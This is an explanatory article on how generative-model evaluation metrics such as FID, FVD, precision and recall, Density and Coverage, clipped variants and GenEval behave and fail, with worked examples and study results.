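It counts only the part of each journey that runs along w. By Pythagoras' theorem, the values for a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the full Fréchet distance. Lee and Kim choose the set so that the first direction accounts for as much of the distance as possible, the second for as much as possible of what remains, and so on.

For example, suppose two features have the same covariances in both sets, but the generated mean is 3 higher on the first feature and 1 higher on the second. Every point moves by (3, 1), so the distance is 3² + 1² = 10. The first feature contributes 9 and the second contributes 1. The direction from one mean to the other accounts for all 10, so the method would pick it first.

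FD(w) can be above zero even when the two sets have the same distribution along w. Suppose both features have a standard deviation of 1 in both sets, but their correlation is +0.6 in the real data and −0.6 in the generated data. Each feature on its own has the same distribution in both sets. The full distance is still 0.8, with each feature contributing 0.4, because points have to move along both axes to reverse the correlation.

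### Why more sampling steps can raise FID

Lee and Kim applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open text-to-image model. Their reference set was COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, many of which show busy scenes. The model generated one image for each of 30,000 captions, using 50 denoising steps, and its FID was 14.6. The first direction accounted for 24.0% of this score, although Inception has 2,048 features. The next two accounted for 3.8% and 2.5%.

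To name the directions, the researchers wrote descriptions of 24 pairs of opposing photographic qualities, such as a single clean subject against a cluttered scene. For each pair, they used CLIP to find the 10% of COCO photographs closest to each end. They took the difference between the two groups' average Inception features as the direction for that quality. The first direction matched a combination of qualities dominated by "composition simplicity", and the generated pictures were on average 0.69 standard deviations closer to the simple end than the COCO photographs. Along the second direction, a mixture of brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor setting, the averages matched, but the generated pictures had only 56% of the photographs' variance.

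The researchers then varied the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50. More steps reduce numerical error, and they raised the pictures' scores on ImageReward, a model that learned people's preferences from their feedback (*Tortoise and Hare Guidance*, 2025), but FID still got worse. About two thirds of the increase in FID lay along the composition direction, where the gap between the averages grew from 0.58 to 0.69 standard deviations as the model's pictures became less like COCO's crowded scenes.

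The composition direction accounts for two thirds of the net increase in distance. Over the first 440 or so directions, the distance rose by 1.62 times the net amount, and small decreases over the remaining directions cancelled the excess. The composition direction accounts for about 41% of that larger rise. Its name is also approximate. When the researchers measured the composition quality itself, it accounted for 10.9% of FID and about two fifths of the increase.

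FID and ImageReward therefore disagree partly because the generated pictures really did move away from the reference set. ImageReward scores each picture separately, without a reference set, so it cannot measure this change. More steps would suit someone who wants attractive pictures, but anyone who needs a substitute for COCO would have reason to worry.

With a different reference set, the same change can improve FID. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, repeated the test with six sets. Extra steps raised FID on COCO, ImageNet and Flickr30K (another set of captioned photographs), but lowered it on two sets of faces. In all six cases, the average of the generated features moved in a similar direction, away from the busy photographs and towards the portraits. The prompts also differed between the sets, so the reference pictures were not the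 only thing that changed.

### Videos that flicker or stand still

The standard metric for generated video, the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), applies FID's formula to features from I3D, a network that learned to recognise human actions. A network can often identify the actions in I3D's training videos without following any movement; for example, a visible saxophone is enough to recognise "playing saxophone".

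*On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2024) tested how much movement affects FVD by distorting real videos in two ways. In one set, every frame of a video had the same warping or blur. In the other, the distortion changed from frame to frame, which made the video flicker. The individual frames were about equally bad in both sets, with FIDs within about 1% of each other. The flicker raised FVD by only 3.6% on a set of face videos and by at most 35.7% on the other five datasets.

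To remove movement altogether, they also took 16,384 videos from a generator, replaced each with its first frame repeated 16 times, and selected 2,048 of these frozen videos to make FVD as low as possible. The table gives the results for DIGAN, a video GAN trained on time-lapse films of the sky. The VideoMAE-v2 network learned by filling in hidden parts of videos, and the researchers used a version trained further on clips in which movement matters.

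| Feature network | Moving videos | Frozen videos | Selected frozen videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 157.1 | 230.6 | 115.6 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 174.8 | 408.2 | 362.8 |

Still pictures scored better than the generator's actual output when the metric used I3D. With VideoMAE-v2, they scored about twice as badly as the moving videos, even though the researchers had made a separate selection to suit that network.

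The two networks can also lead to different rankings of generators. Ge and colleagues compared StyleGAN-V, a video generator, with a variant whose 128-frame videos fell into repeated patterns. The faulty variant scored better than the original when I3D was used (172.7 against 190.8, where lower is better), but worse when VideoMAE-v2 was used (616.7 against 332.8). To find the cause, the researchers compared two similar networks trained on the same videos, one to name actions and the other to fill in hidden parts. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from training the network to fill in hidden parts.

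Lee and Kim rebuilt the flicker test in 2026 and split the distances into directions. With motion blur, adding flicker raised FVD by 7% to 41% with I3D, depending on the severity of the blur, and by 177% to 263% with VideoMAE-v2. They identified the ten directions that the constant distortion affected most and the ten that the flicker affected most. At medium severity with I3D, 66% of the flickering videos' distance lay along the distortion directions and 27% along the flicker directions. With VideoMAE-v2, the shares were 18% and 61%. The two groups of directions overlap, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.

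The contrast was weaker for a real generator, the text-to-video model ModelScope. In I3D's features, 29% of the distance between ModelScope's videos and real ones lay along the distortion directions and 15% along the flicker directions. In VideoMAE-v2's features, just under 10% lay along each. Most of the distance lay outside both groups of directions, so detecting flicker does not by itself account for most of what is wrong with a generated video.

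### Whether a better network solves the problem

CLIP and VideoMAE-v2 corrected real mistakes, and researchers who still use Inception or I3D alone have good reason to add a second network. But several results suggest that choosing the right network would not be enough.

CLIP's resistance in the face experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues selected faces to lower the Inception-based score, so they showed that CLIP does not share Inception's particular weakness, but not how far a CLIP-based score would fall if faces were selected to lower it. In their video tests, Ge and colleagues did target the newer network, VideoMAE-v2. When they selected from ordinary moving videos, FVD fell by 25% to 60% with VideoMAE-v2 and by 40% to 70% with I3D. Some of that fall reflected a real improvement, because the selection dropped visibly bad videos.

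Replacing the network also leaves the rest of the metric unchanged. Chen reports that artificial features can score better than real ones on the Fréchet distance with DINO, a network that learned from pictures without labels, just as they can with Inception. Lee and Pak replaced Inception with DINO's successor, DINOv2, which a comparison of metrics with human judgement had recommended. The effect of extra sampling steps still depended on the reference set. How tightly the reference pictures cluster explained 83% of the variation between sets with DINOv2 and 71% with Inception, although six sets are few for such an estimate. Lee and Kim found the same shift towards simple compositions with DINOv2, and it was larger, at 2.2 standard deviations. The agreement between the two networks makes it less likely that the shift was a quirk of Inception.

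A feature network also suits some kinds of picture better than others. *M3-Score* (2026), on generated medical scans, points out that CLIP was trained on everyday images and is not equipped to assess fine anatomical detail and signs of disease. Even a specialised network can give unexpected weight to some differences. Protein FID compares generated protein structures with real ones using ESM3, a protein network, and its designers wanted it to expose generators that produce only a narrow range of easily folded shapes. They attributed part of the gap between generated and real proteins to missing beta sheets, which are one of the two main building patterns in proteins, along with alpha helices. Lee and Kim examined structures from a generator called La-Proteina, 58% of which had no beta sheet at all. They found that the direction from helices to sheets accounted for only 5.5% of the distance,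 while a single direction that they associate with overly regular structures accounted for 66%.

Every feature network has to discard information. Inception reduces the 268,203 numbers in a 299-by-299-pixel colour picture to 2,048. Some of this loss is useful, since a metric's score should not change when a picture shifts by two pixels. But a network that ignores small shifts, lighting or background treats those differences as unimportant, which may suit one use and be wrong for another.

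A score therefore depends on both the generator and the feature network, including the network's exact weights. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured the same StyleGAN2 face generator with the Inception-v3 versions supplied for TensorFlow and PyTorch, which have different weights. FID was 5.30 with one and 3.69 with the other, a difference that could be mistaken for a major advance. They advised researchers to use the TensorFlow version when comparing FIDs, and to check any improvement with a network that was not trained on ImageNet.

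## Measuring fidelity and coverage separately

FID and KID each give a single distance, whichever feature network they use. Suppose one generator produces only cats when the reference set is half cats and half dogs, and another produces half cats and half dogs when the reference set is only cats. The first lacks variety, and the second produces the wrong animal half the time. Each metric gives both generators the same score, because swapping the real and generated sets does not change the distance.

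Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*. Their reference set held images from the first five of the ten classes. They used other real images in place of a generator's output, starting with one class and adding more until they had all ten. FID was best at five classes, as it should be, but about the same for four classes as for six. IS has no reference set, and it generally kept rising as they added classes.

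They also found two GANs for handwritten digits that both had an FID of 49. One produced clear digits but left out some of the ten, while the other produced all ten badly. A digit classifier's average confidence was 96.7% on the first GAN's pictures and 88.6% on the second's. ZID's sign can show whether a generator has too little variety or too much, but a generator can both make poor pictures and lack variety, so a full diagnosis needs one number for quality and another for variety.

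### Precision and recall as a curve

Sajjadi and colleagues called their two numbers precision and recall. Precision is the share of the generator's output that the real distribution could also have produced. Recall is the share of the real distribution that the generator could have produced. These definitions are easy to apply when the distributions differ only in which kinds of picture they contain, but harder when both contain the same kinds in different proportions, because the mismatch could count against either number.

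They therefore let the two numbers trade off. Let P be the real distribution and Q the generated one. Q has precision α at recall β if the two have a common part μ such that

P = βμ + (1 − β)ν_P and Q = αμ + (1 − α)ν_Q.

Here ν_P is what the generator misses and ν_Q is what it adds. Different choices of μ give different pairs of α and β, which form a curve. To draw it, an evaluator picks a series of positive weights λ and calculates

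α(λ) = sum over all kinds of picture of min(λP, Q), and β(λ) = α(λ)/λ.

For example, suppose real pictures are 50% cats and 50% dogs, while the generator produces 90% cats and 10% dogs.

| λ | Precision α | Recall β |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.20 | 1.00 |

None of the generator's output is surplus if it only has to cover 56% of the real distribution, but 80% is surplus if it has to cover everything, including all the dogs. The precision-recall curves of the two GANs with an FID of 49 crossed at a recall of about 0.6. The GAN with clear digits had higher precision below that point, and the GAN that drew all ten digits had higher precision above it.

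The highest precision and the highest recall in the table are both 1, because every generated picture shows a real kind of animal and every real kind appears. An evaluator who reported only these two values would miss the shortage of dogs.

To apply the method to pictures, Sajjadi and colleagues grouped the Inception features of real and generated pictures into 20 clusters and compared how many of each were in every cluster. They tested 100 settings each of seven types of GAN and a variational autoencoder (VAE), a type of generator known for blurry pictures. On pictures of clothing, the VAEs generally had lower precision than the GANs, higher recall, or both. The method also detected missing topics in a collection of sentences.

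Most researchers have since preferred single numbers to curves, though work on curves continues. In *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025) estimate whole curves by treating the comparison as a classification problem. They point out that several of the best-known precision and recall metrics capture only the curve's extreme values.

### Balls around each picture

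The most influential of these single-number versions comes from Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, who published *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) three years before their study of ImageNet classes in FID. Their method estimates which regions of feature space each distribution occupies:

1. Turn every real and generated picture into a list of features, which is a point in feature space.
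2. Around each real point, draw a ball that reaches to its k-th nearest real neighbour. The usual setting is k = 3, with 50,000 pictures in each set.
3. Count the generated points that fall inside at least one ball. Their share of all generated points is the Precision.
4. Swap the roles. Draw the balls around the generated points, and count the real points inside at least one of them. Their share of all real points is the Recall.

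The balls are small where points are crowded and large where they are sparse, which makes the method vulnerable to outliers. For example, six real points might lie at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 14 on a single feature, with k = 2. The outlier at 14 has its second-nearest neighbour at 3, so its ball has a radius of 11 and stretches from 3 to 25. The other five balls together cover only −2 to 6.

Suppose a generator produces points at 0.3, 0.6, 8, 12 and 20. Only the first two are close to real data, but all five lie inside some ball, so Precision is 100%. Without the outlier, it would be 40%.

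Recall goes wrong too. The generated points are so spread out that their balls are huge and contain all six real points. The bad points therefore raise recall, the score for variety, to 100%, although the generator produced nothing near 2, 3 or 4.

### Density and Coverage

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, kept the balls but changed what they count. With M generated pictures, their two formulas are

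Density = (1/kM) × the sum, over all generated pictures, of the number of real balls each one falls in,

Coverage = the share of real pictures whose ball contains at least one generated picture.

A picture that lies only in an outlier's ball adds little to Density, because that ball counts as one out of k. In the small example, 0.3 and 0.6 each fall in two balls and the three bad points each fall in one, so Density is (2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1)/(2 × 5) = 0.7. Coverage uses balls only around real pictures, which usually include fewer outliers than generated ones.

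| Score | With the outlier | Without the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 40% |
| Density | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Recall | 100% | 100% |
| Coverage | 50% | 40% |

The outlier still affects the new scores, but much less than it affects Precision, and Coverage shows that the generator missed part of the data.

Naeem and colleagues found the same pattern in larger tests. They sorted pictures from a face generator and a bedroom generator into ordinary ones and outliers, which were often distorted. Adding the outliers to the ordinary pictures raised Recall by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms, but raised Coverage by less than 2%.

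Naeem and colleagues also compared two samples from the same 64-dimensional bell curve, where both fidelity and coverage should be perfect. Precision was 0.68 and Recall 0.67, while Density was 1.06 and Coverage 0.97. A real picture's ball contains no generated pictures only if its k nearest neighbours, among all real and generated pictures, are all real. With large sets of equal size from the same distribution, each neighbour is as likely to be generated as real, so the chance that all k are real is 1/2^k. Expected Coverage is therefore 1 − 1/2^k, or about 0.97 for k = 5, whatever the data look like. For this reason, they recommended k = 5 and 10,000 pictures per set.

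In another test, the real data had ten clusters and the generator gradually shifted its output to one of them. Coverage fell gradually, but recall did not reflect the shift until that cluster made up 90% of the output. As with the shortage of dogs, the other clusters still appeared, but too rarely.

Density's own drawback is that it has no upper limit. A value of 1.2 could mean that the generator favours the most typical pictures, or that something has gone wrong.

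### Thirty criteria for twelve metrics

By 2025, researchers had proposed several more pairs of metrics, each of which fixed a particular failure of its predecessors. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, checked whether the repairs had caused new failures. They began with six requirements. A metric should

- serve a clear purpose, such as giving interpretable information about how real and generated data differ;
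- have few settings to choose, with clear effects;
- work with the amount of real data available, which they took to be 1,000 items;
- have clear upper and lower bounds;
- ignore changes that do not affect quality, such as a change of units;
- be quick to compute.

They then collected failures from earlier papers, added some of their own, and turned each into a simple test on artificial data. Because they designed both distributions, they knew how a good metric should behave. In one test, the generated bell curve moves across the real one, so both scores should start near 0, rise to 1 when the curves match and fall again. Other tests remove clusters, add new ones, introduce a single outlier or change the sample size. A program used averages over ten runs to decide whether each metric passed. If a test required an exact value, the metric usually had to come within 0.05 of it. Many tests used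 data with 1, 8 and 64 dimensions, and a metric had to pass in all three.

The tests yielded 30 pass-or-fail criteria per metric. Every metric failed at least 12.

| Pair of metrics | Main idea | Fidelity metric: criteria failed | Coverage metric: criteria failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved Precision and Recall (2019) | Balls around each point | 19 | 21 |
| Density and Coverage (2020) | Real balls only, counted differently | 12 | 17 |
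| α-Precision and β-Recall (2022) | A trained network packs the data into one large ball | 19 | 21 |
| Precision Cover and Recall Cover (2023) | A ball must contain several points to count | 20 | 17 |
| Symmetric Precision and Recall (2023) | The lower of two versions of each score | 20 | 21 |
| Probabilistic Precision and Recall (2023) | A probability replaces the in-or-out decision | 17 | 20 |

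All twelve failed some of the same tests. In one, the two distributions lie six standard deviations apart in one feature and match in up to 1,000 others. Both scores should be near zero because the distributions hardly overlap, but the matching features hide the difference. With one matching feature, the average squared distance is 4 between two real points and 40 between a real point and a generated one. With 1,000 matching features, the averages are 2,002 and 2,038, so generated points are hardly farther away than real ones. Inception produces 2,048 features, and a flaw that affects only a few of them could go undetected for the same reason.

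All twelve also failed when the sample size varied. The two distributions overlapped by 20%, so both scores should have settled near 0.2. None came close, and when both sets grew together, none had stabilised by 1,000 items.

The totals are a rough guide, because they give every check equal weight. Two of the 30 checks concern the difference between whole numbers and decimals, which matters for tables of data but hardly for pictures. Räisä and colleagues accept that some checks will be irrelevant to a given use, and that artificial data are less complex than real data. But they argue that too many checks would have to be irrelevant for any of the metrics to be acceptable, and that a metric which fails in simple cases is unlikely to work in complicated ones. The second argument is weaker for pictures than for tables, because the tests did not use an image feature network, which can make real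 and generated pictures easier or harder to tell apart.

Their advice depends on what an evaluator needs to know:

- None of the metrics can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms. They can only help to compare generators.
- If the amount of real data depends on choices made while preparing it, the evaluator should check how much the scores change with its size.
- To detect lost or invented clusters, they prefer Improved Precision and the probabilistic pair.
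- Where outliers are likely, they advise against Improved Precision, Improved Recall and Symmetric Precision.
- If several metrics suit the task, the evaluator should compute all of them and see whether they lead to the same conclusion.

Improved Precision handles clusters well but outliers badly, so the advice on clusters can conflict with the advice on outliers when data contain both, as real data often do.

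### Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, aimed to provide the absolute scores that Räisä and colleagues had found missing. They started from a weakness in Density. If two generated pictures score 1.5 each and a third scores 0, the average is a seemingly perfect 1, even though one picture in three is bad.

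Clipped Density limits each generated picture's score to 1, which lowers the average in this example to 2/3. It also limits every ball's radius to the median radius. In the earlier example with the outlier at 14, the median is 1.5, so none of the three bad points now lies in a ball, and the average becomes 0.4, the true share of good points. The evaluator then divides the result by the real data's score when compared with themselves and caps the quotient at 1.

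The effect on real generators can be large. ResFlow, an older generator, had a Density of 2.47 on CIFAR-10, the highest of the 13 generators tested, but a Clipped Density of 0.00. Four unusual real photographs, including a nearly grey picture of a ship, each had more than 10,000 of ResFlow's 50,000 pictures inside its ball.

With N real pictures, Clipped Coverage starts from

(1/N) × the sum, over all real pictures, of min(number of generated pictures in its ball / k, 1).

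A single generated picture is no longer enough to cover a real one fully, so the generator has to produce common kinds of picture often. Salvy and colleagues then rescale the result so that it falls linearly as noise replaces good pictures. If 30% of an otherwise perfect set is noise, both clipped scores should be about 0.7. The team confirmed this on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a collection of music.

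This gives the scores a fixed meaning, which the earlier metrics lacked. A Clipped Density of 0.4, about the best for any generator on CIFAR-10, means that the pictures score the same as a mixture of 40% real photographs and 60% noise. A generator could get this score because 60% of its pictures are bad or because most of them are slightly off. A hospital considering synthetic X-rays would still have to decide what score is good enough. A very low score is easier to interpret. One generator of chest X-rays scored 0.06 for fidelity and 0.03 for coverage, and Salvy and colleagues reasonably concluded that it was not fit for use.

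They also tested their metrics against the 30 criteria. Clipped Density failed 11 and Clipped Coverage 16, while the original Density and Coverage failed 13 and 17 in the same run. Seven results for the older metrics differed from those of Räisä and colleagues because the random seeds had changed, so improvements of one or two criteria mean little.

Salvy and colleagues dispute four of Clipped Coverage's failures. In two, it narrowly missed the required score of 0.95, with 0.947 and 0.941. The other two come from a test in which the generator invents new clusters while its total output stays the same. Clipped Coverage falls because fewer pictures are left for the real clusters, but the criteria require it to stay high. The correct result depends on whether coverage means that every kind of picture appears or that each appears often enough. Even if all four count as passes, Clipped Coverage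 fails 12 criteria.

The remaining failures include the tests that vary the sample size, which matter for an absolute score. The best clipped scores on real datasets were about 0.4 for CIFAR-10 and for faces, 0.7 for bedrooms and 1.0 for ImageNet, so scores were generally higher on datasets with more training pictures. Generators may learn better from more data, but these results do not rule out that the metric itself favours certain datasets. Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage therefore answer part of the complaint by making scores meaningful within a dataset, but nobody has shown that 0.7 on one dataset is as good as 0.7 on another.

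### Counting duplicates and training classifiers

Two older methods test coverage more directly. The generators they examined are long out of date, but the methods still work.

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs Actually Learn the Distribution?*, used the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is about 50%, although there are 365 possible days. In general, if a generator can produce N different pictures, all equally likely, the chance of at least one duplicate among s pictures is about

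1 − exp(−s²/2N).

This reaches 50% when s is about 1.18 times the square root of N. An evaluator can therefore roughly estimate N by finding the batch size at which duplicates appear half the time and squaring it. Arora and Zhang used a program to find the most similar pairs in each batch, then judged by eye whether they were near-duplicates.

Batches of about 400 images from DCGAN, an early GAN trained on about 200,000 celebrity photographs, contained duplicates half the time. That suggests DCGAN could produce around 160,000 different faces, fewer than in its training set. Another GAN, ALI, needed batches of about 1,000 to produce duplicates as often, which suggests a million different faces. Both numbers are far smaller than the number of possible human faces.

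If some faces are much more likely than others, duplicates appear sooner, so a generator may produce many rare faces that the estimate misses. The test also doesn't measure whether the variety is the right kind, so a generator of random noise would do well on it by never producing duplicates.

Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, instead tested whether generated pictures could replace real ones as training data. They trained a classifier only on pictures from BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN at the time, and tested it on real ImageNet photographs. The classifier classified about 43% of them correctly, compared with 73% when it was trained on real photographs. Training on pictures from VQ-VAE-2, which is not a GAN, raised accuracy to about 55%, although VQ-VAE-2 had a much worse FID than BigGAN-deep.

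A classifier needs examples from the full range of each class, so missing variety lowers its accuracy. The accuracy for each class also shows which classes the generator produces poorly. But unrealistic pictures can lower accuracy too, so this test does not separate coverage from fidelity. It also only works for generators that produce pictures of a requested class.

### Trading coverage for fidelity

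Developers can often raise a generator's fidelity without retraining it, by giving up some coverage. A GAN turns random numbers into pictures, and unusual numbers tend to give unusual and often worse pictures. Truncation keeps the numbers close to their average. The setting ψ controls how close, with 1 meaning no truncation and smaller values meaning more. When Naeem and colleagues lowered ψ for StyleGAN's faces, Precision and Density rose while Recall and Coverage fell.

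Lowering the truncation parameter ψ does not always reduce coverage at first. Salvy and colleagues measured StyleGAN's generated bedrooms at ψ = 1, 0.7 and 0.5. From 1 to 0.7, both fidelity and coverage improved, because more of the images resembled common kinds of bedroom that the generator had barely covered before. From 0.7 to 0.5, fidelity rose further but coverage fell, because many real bedrooms no longer had any generated image near them.

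A model can also lose coverage without gaining fidelity. When Naeem and colleagues truncated a VAE trained on handwritten digits, its Coverage fell from 0.411 to 0.291, while its Density barely changed, from 0.208 to 0.205. The model's error in reconstructing test digits, a likelihood-based measure, changed only from 41.4 to 40.2 and did not reflect the lost coverage.

In diffusion models, guidance has a similar effect, as Chen's test showed. Salvy and colleagues found that guidance raised the Clipped Density of DiT-XL/2 on ImageNet from 0.74 to 1, where the score is capped. Without the cap it would have been about 1.6, meaning the generated pictures were closer to typical ImageNet photographs than real ImageNet photographs are. They treat values above 1 as a sign that the generator is producing images from only part of the real distribution. The cap makes the score easier to interpret but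 hides this sign.

A metric that scores each picture separately and averages the scores rewards a generator for giving up variety. Let s(x) be the score of picture x and Q(x) the probability that the generator produces it. The average is the sum of Q(x)s(x) over all pictures. Moving probability from any picture that scores below the average to one that scores above it raises the average, so the generator with the highest possible average produces only the top-scoring picture.

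Suppose real photographs come in three equally common kinds that score 9, 7 and 5, perhaps because people find sunsets more attractive than car parks. A generator that matches the real distribution averages 7. If it stops producing the lowest-scoring kind, it averages 8, and if it produces only the highest-scoring kind, it averages 9. Each loss of variety raises the generator's average further above that of the real photographs.

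ImageReward works this way, and so does Precision, which scores each generated picture 1 or 0. A generator that produced the same typical face every time would have a Precision of 100% but a Recall close to zero.

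## Where metrics and human judgement disagree

Precision and ImageReward score pictures one at a time, and so do the people in most rating studies. Researchers still treat human ratings as the standard for checking a metric. When a metric and people rank generators differently, the metric may be wrong, the two may be measuring different properties, or the human study may be unreliable.

### A test with over 1,000 people

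Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) ran the largest comparison of its time in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They tested 41 generators, which are now out of date, on four datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, bedrooms and faces. They adapted a task that Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) had designed for GANs in *HYPE*.

Each participant saw pictures from one generator, mixed with an equal number of real pictures from its training set. The pictures appeared one at a time, with no time limit. The participant said whether each was real or generated, then saw the correct answer. Each participant judged 40 practice pictures and then 200 test pictures. The human error rate is the share of the 200 that a participant got wrong. A rate of 50% would mean that people were only guessing. At least 25 people assessed each generator, and in total 1,036 paid participants gave more than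 207,000 responses.

On CIFAR-10, ImageNet and bedrooms, people made significantly more errors telling real pictures from generated ones when the generator was a diffusion model than when it was any other type, so the diffusion models' pictures looked the most realistic. On faces, the error rate for the one diffusion model tested did not differ significantly from the rates for the GANs. FID, however, often favoured the GANs, including on bedrooms. The last column gives the Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features, which has a different scale from FID.

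| Bedroom generator | Type | FID | Human error rate | Distance with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-Projected GAN | GAN | 1.79 | 14.8% | 548 |
| ADM | Diffusion | 2.20 | 38.7% | 60 |
| Projected GAN | GAN | 2.23 | 14.2% | 636 |
| StyleGAN | GAN | 2.65 | 21.7% | 240 |
| iDDPM | Diffusion | 4.54 | 29.7% | 166 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 5.18 | 26.7% | 230 |

On ImageNet, the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 had the best FID of 11 generators (2.80), with an error rate of 28.6%. StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, had the second-best FID (2.91) but the lowest error rate (15.3%).

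Stein and colleagues computed 17 metrics, including IS, KID, Precision and Density. Except on CIFAR-10, none of the common metrics correlated strongly with the human error rate when computed with Inception features.

### Ruling out other explanations

FID depends on coverage as well as fidelity, while the human error rate reflects only fidelity. If diffusion models made realistic but repetitive pictures, they would deserve a worse FID. Stein and colleagues checked for this on ImageNet by computing each class's Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct pictures a set effectively contains. The score is 1 if all the pictures are identical and equals the number of pictures if none are alike. GigaGAN, a GAN, was further from the variety of real photographs than most of the diffusion models, yet it had a better FID than every diffusion model except DiT-XL/2.

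People might also have mistaken unusual pictures for fakes, which would count against a generator with a lot of variety. About 13 people had judged each real picture, so the researchers could check whether people called rare ones fake more often than common ones. They found no such link for ImageNet or faces, and a weak one for CIFAR-10 and bedrooms. The link in the bedroom set came from a few computer-rendered scenes among the real photographs, and it disappeared when the researchers removed the 6% of real pictures that people most often called fake.

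Changing the feature network made a much larger difference than changing the formula. With any given network, the Fréchet distance and KID's kernel distance gave nearly the same rankings. In the study's published scores for ten ImageNet generators, the correlation between distance and human error rate is about zero with Inception and −0.75 with DINOv2. The correlation should be negative, because a more realistic generator should cause more human errors and have a smaller distance. These figures exclude an eleventh generator, a version of DiT-XL/2 that the researchers had deliberately made less varied.

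Stein and colleagues recommended replacing Inception with DINOv2 in all such metrics. The improvement was smaller for faces, where the published scores give a correlation of only about −0.45. InsGen, a GAN, had the second-highest error rate of the nine face generators but ranked sixth when scored with DINOv2.

### Detecting copied training pictures

A generator that replayed its training pictures, like the lookup table that Theis and colleagues described, would do perfectly in this test, because nobody could do better than chance. Stein and colleagues therefore had to check whether the best generators were copying. For each generated picture, they found the closest training picture, pixel by pixel, and calculated

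(distance to that training picture) ÷ (average distance from that training picture to its own nearest neighbours).

A very low ratio suggests that the picture is a copy. The division is needed because a plain picture, such as an aeroplane against a clear sky, can be close to many others without being a copy of any of them.

Most of the CIFAR-10 generators produced near-exact copies of training pictures. On ImageNet and the bedroom and face datasets, the researchers found no conclusive pixel-level copies, although just under 0.5% of DiT-XL/2's pictures closely resembled a particular training photograph. Copying therefore does not explain the good DINOv2 scores on these three datasets. The search could not rule out that generators combine pieces of several training pictures.

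Three existing metrics for detecting copying proved unreliable. When the researchers replaced the training set with test pictures that the generators had not trained on, two of the metrics gave almost the same results. One of these, the C_T score, should be strongly negative when a generator copies. On artificial data with five clusters, a generator that copied its training data scored −25, but one that produced only the five cluster centres scored −16, so a strongly negative score can also result from a lack of variety. The pixel ratio worked better, but evaluators have to tune its threshold by hand.

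### Prompt-matching judges that go out of date

People who use a text-to-image model want a picture of what they asked for, but neither FID nor a real-or-fake test checks for that. Automated metrics now do much of this checking. Some, like ImageReward, predict which pictures people will prefer, and their scores can rise while FID gets worse. Others check whether the picture matches the prompt.

CLIPScore compares CLIP's features for a picture with those for its text. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, found that CLIPScore could no longer separate good generators from real photographs. Photographs scored 0.76 with their own captions, while pictures from Stable Diffusion scored 0.78 and those from Lafite, a GAN trained with CLIP's help, scored 0.82. People rated the match between picture and caption in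 the opposite order, giving photographs 4.78 out of 5, Stable Diffusion 4.35 and Lafite 3.73.

GenEval, a popular benchmark, tests simpler skills. Its 553 prompts ask for particular objects, numbers, colours and positions. An object detector finds the objects in each picture, and CLIP identifies their colours. According to *GenEval* (2023), the benchmark's verdict on whether a picture fits its prompt matched a person's 83% of the time, while two people agreed 88% of the time.

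In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) repeated this check with eight generators released over about three years. Three people judged whether each picture matched its prompt, and the majority decided. The researchers also tested six of the generators with longer, more detailed versions of the prompts, for a total of 23,226 judgements. The table shows some of the results for the original prompts.

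| Generator | GenEval score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The gap between GenEval's scores and human judgement grew from about 3 points or less for the two oldest generators to 17.7 for Gemini, while papers usually report improvements of only 2 or 3 points. GenEval also ranked Gemini below Bagel and Qwen-Image, but people ranked it first. With the detailed prompts, Gemini scored 96.7% by human judgement and 82.1% on GenEval. GenEval's lower score hid that the benchmark had become too easy.

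GenEval's detector was trained on COCO photographs, and pictures from newer generators look less like them. In one case it labelled a toothbrush in the sky as a bird. GenEval also rejects some positions when two objects overlap too much, so it is likely to fail a picture that correctly shows a suitcase under a table. *EPIC* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures that GenEval had failed and judged 190 of them correct. The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't measure how many bad pictures GenEval passes.

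The replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts with three to ten elements each. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep", for example, has five. Humans judged that the best generator got every element right for only 35.8% of prompts.

A model that can read images scores these pictures by answering one question about each element. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the correct answers. If four elements score 1 and the fifth scores 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.82 but the geometric mean is 0.63, so the geometric mean penalises a missing element more heavily. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, this method scored a correct picture above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore, a method from *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) that uses a single question about the whole prompt.

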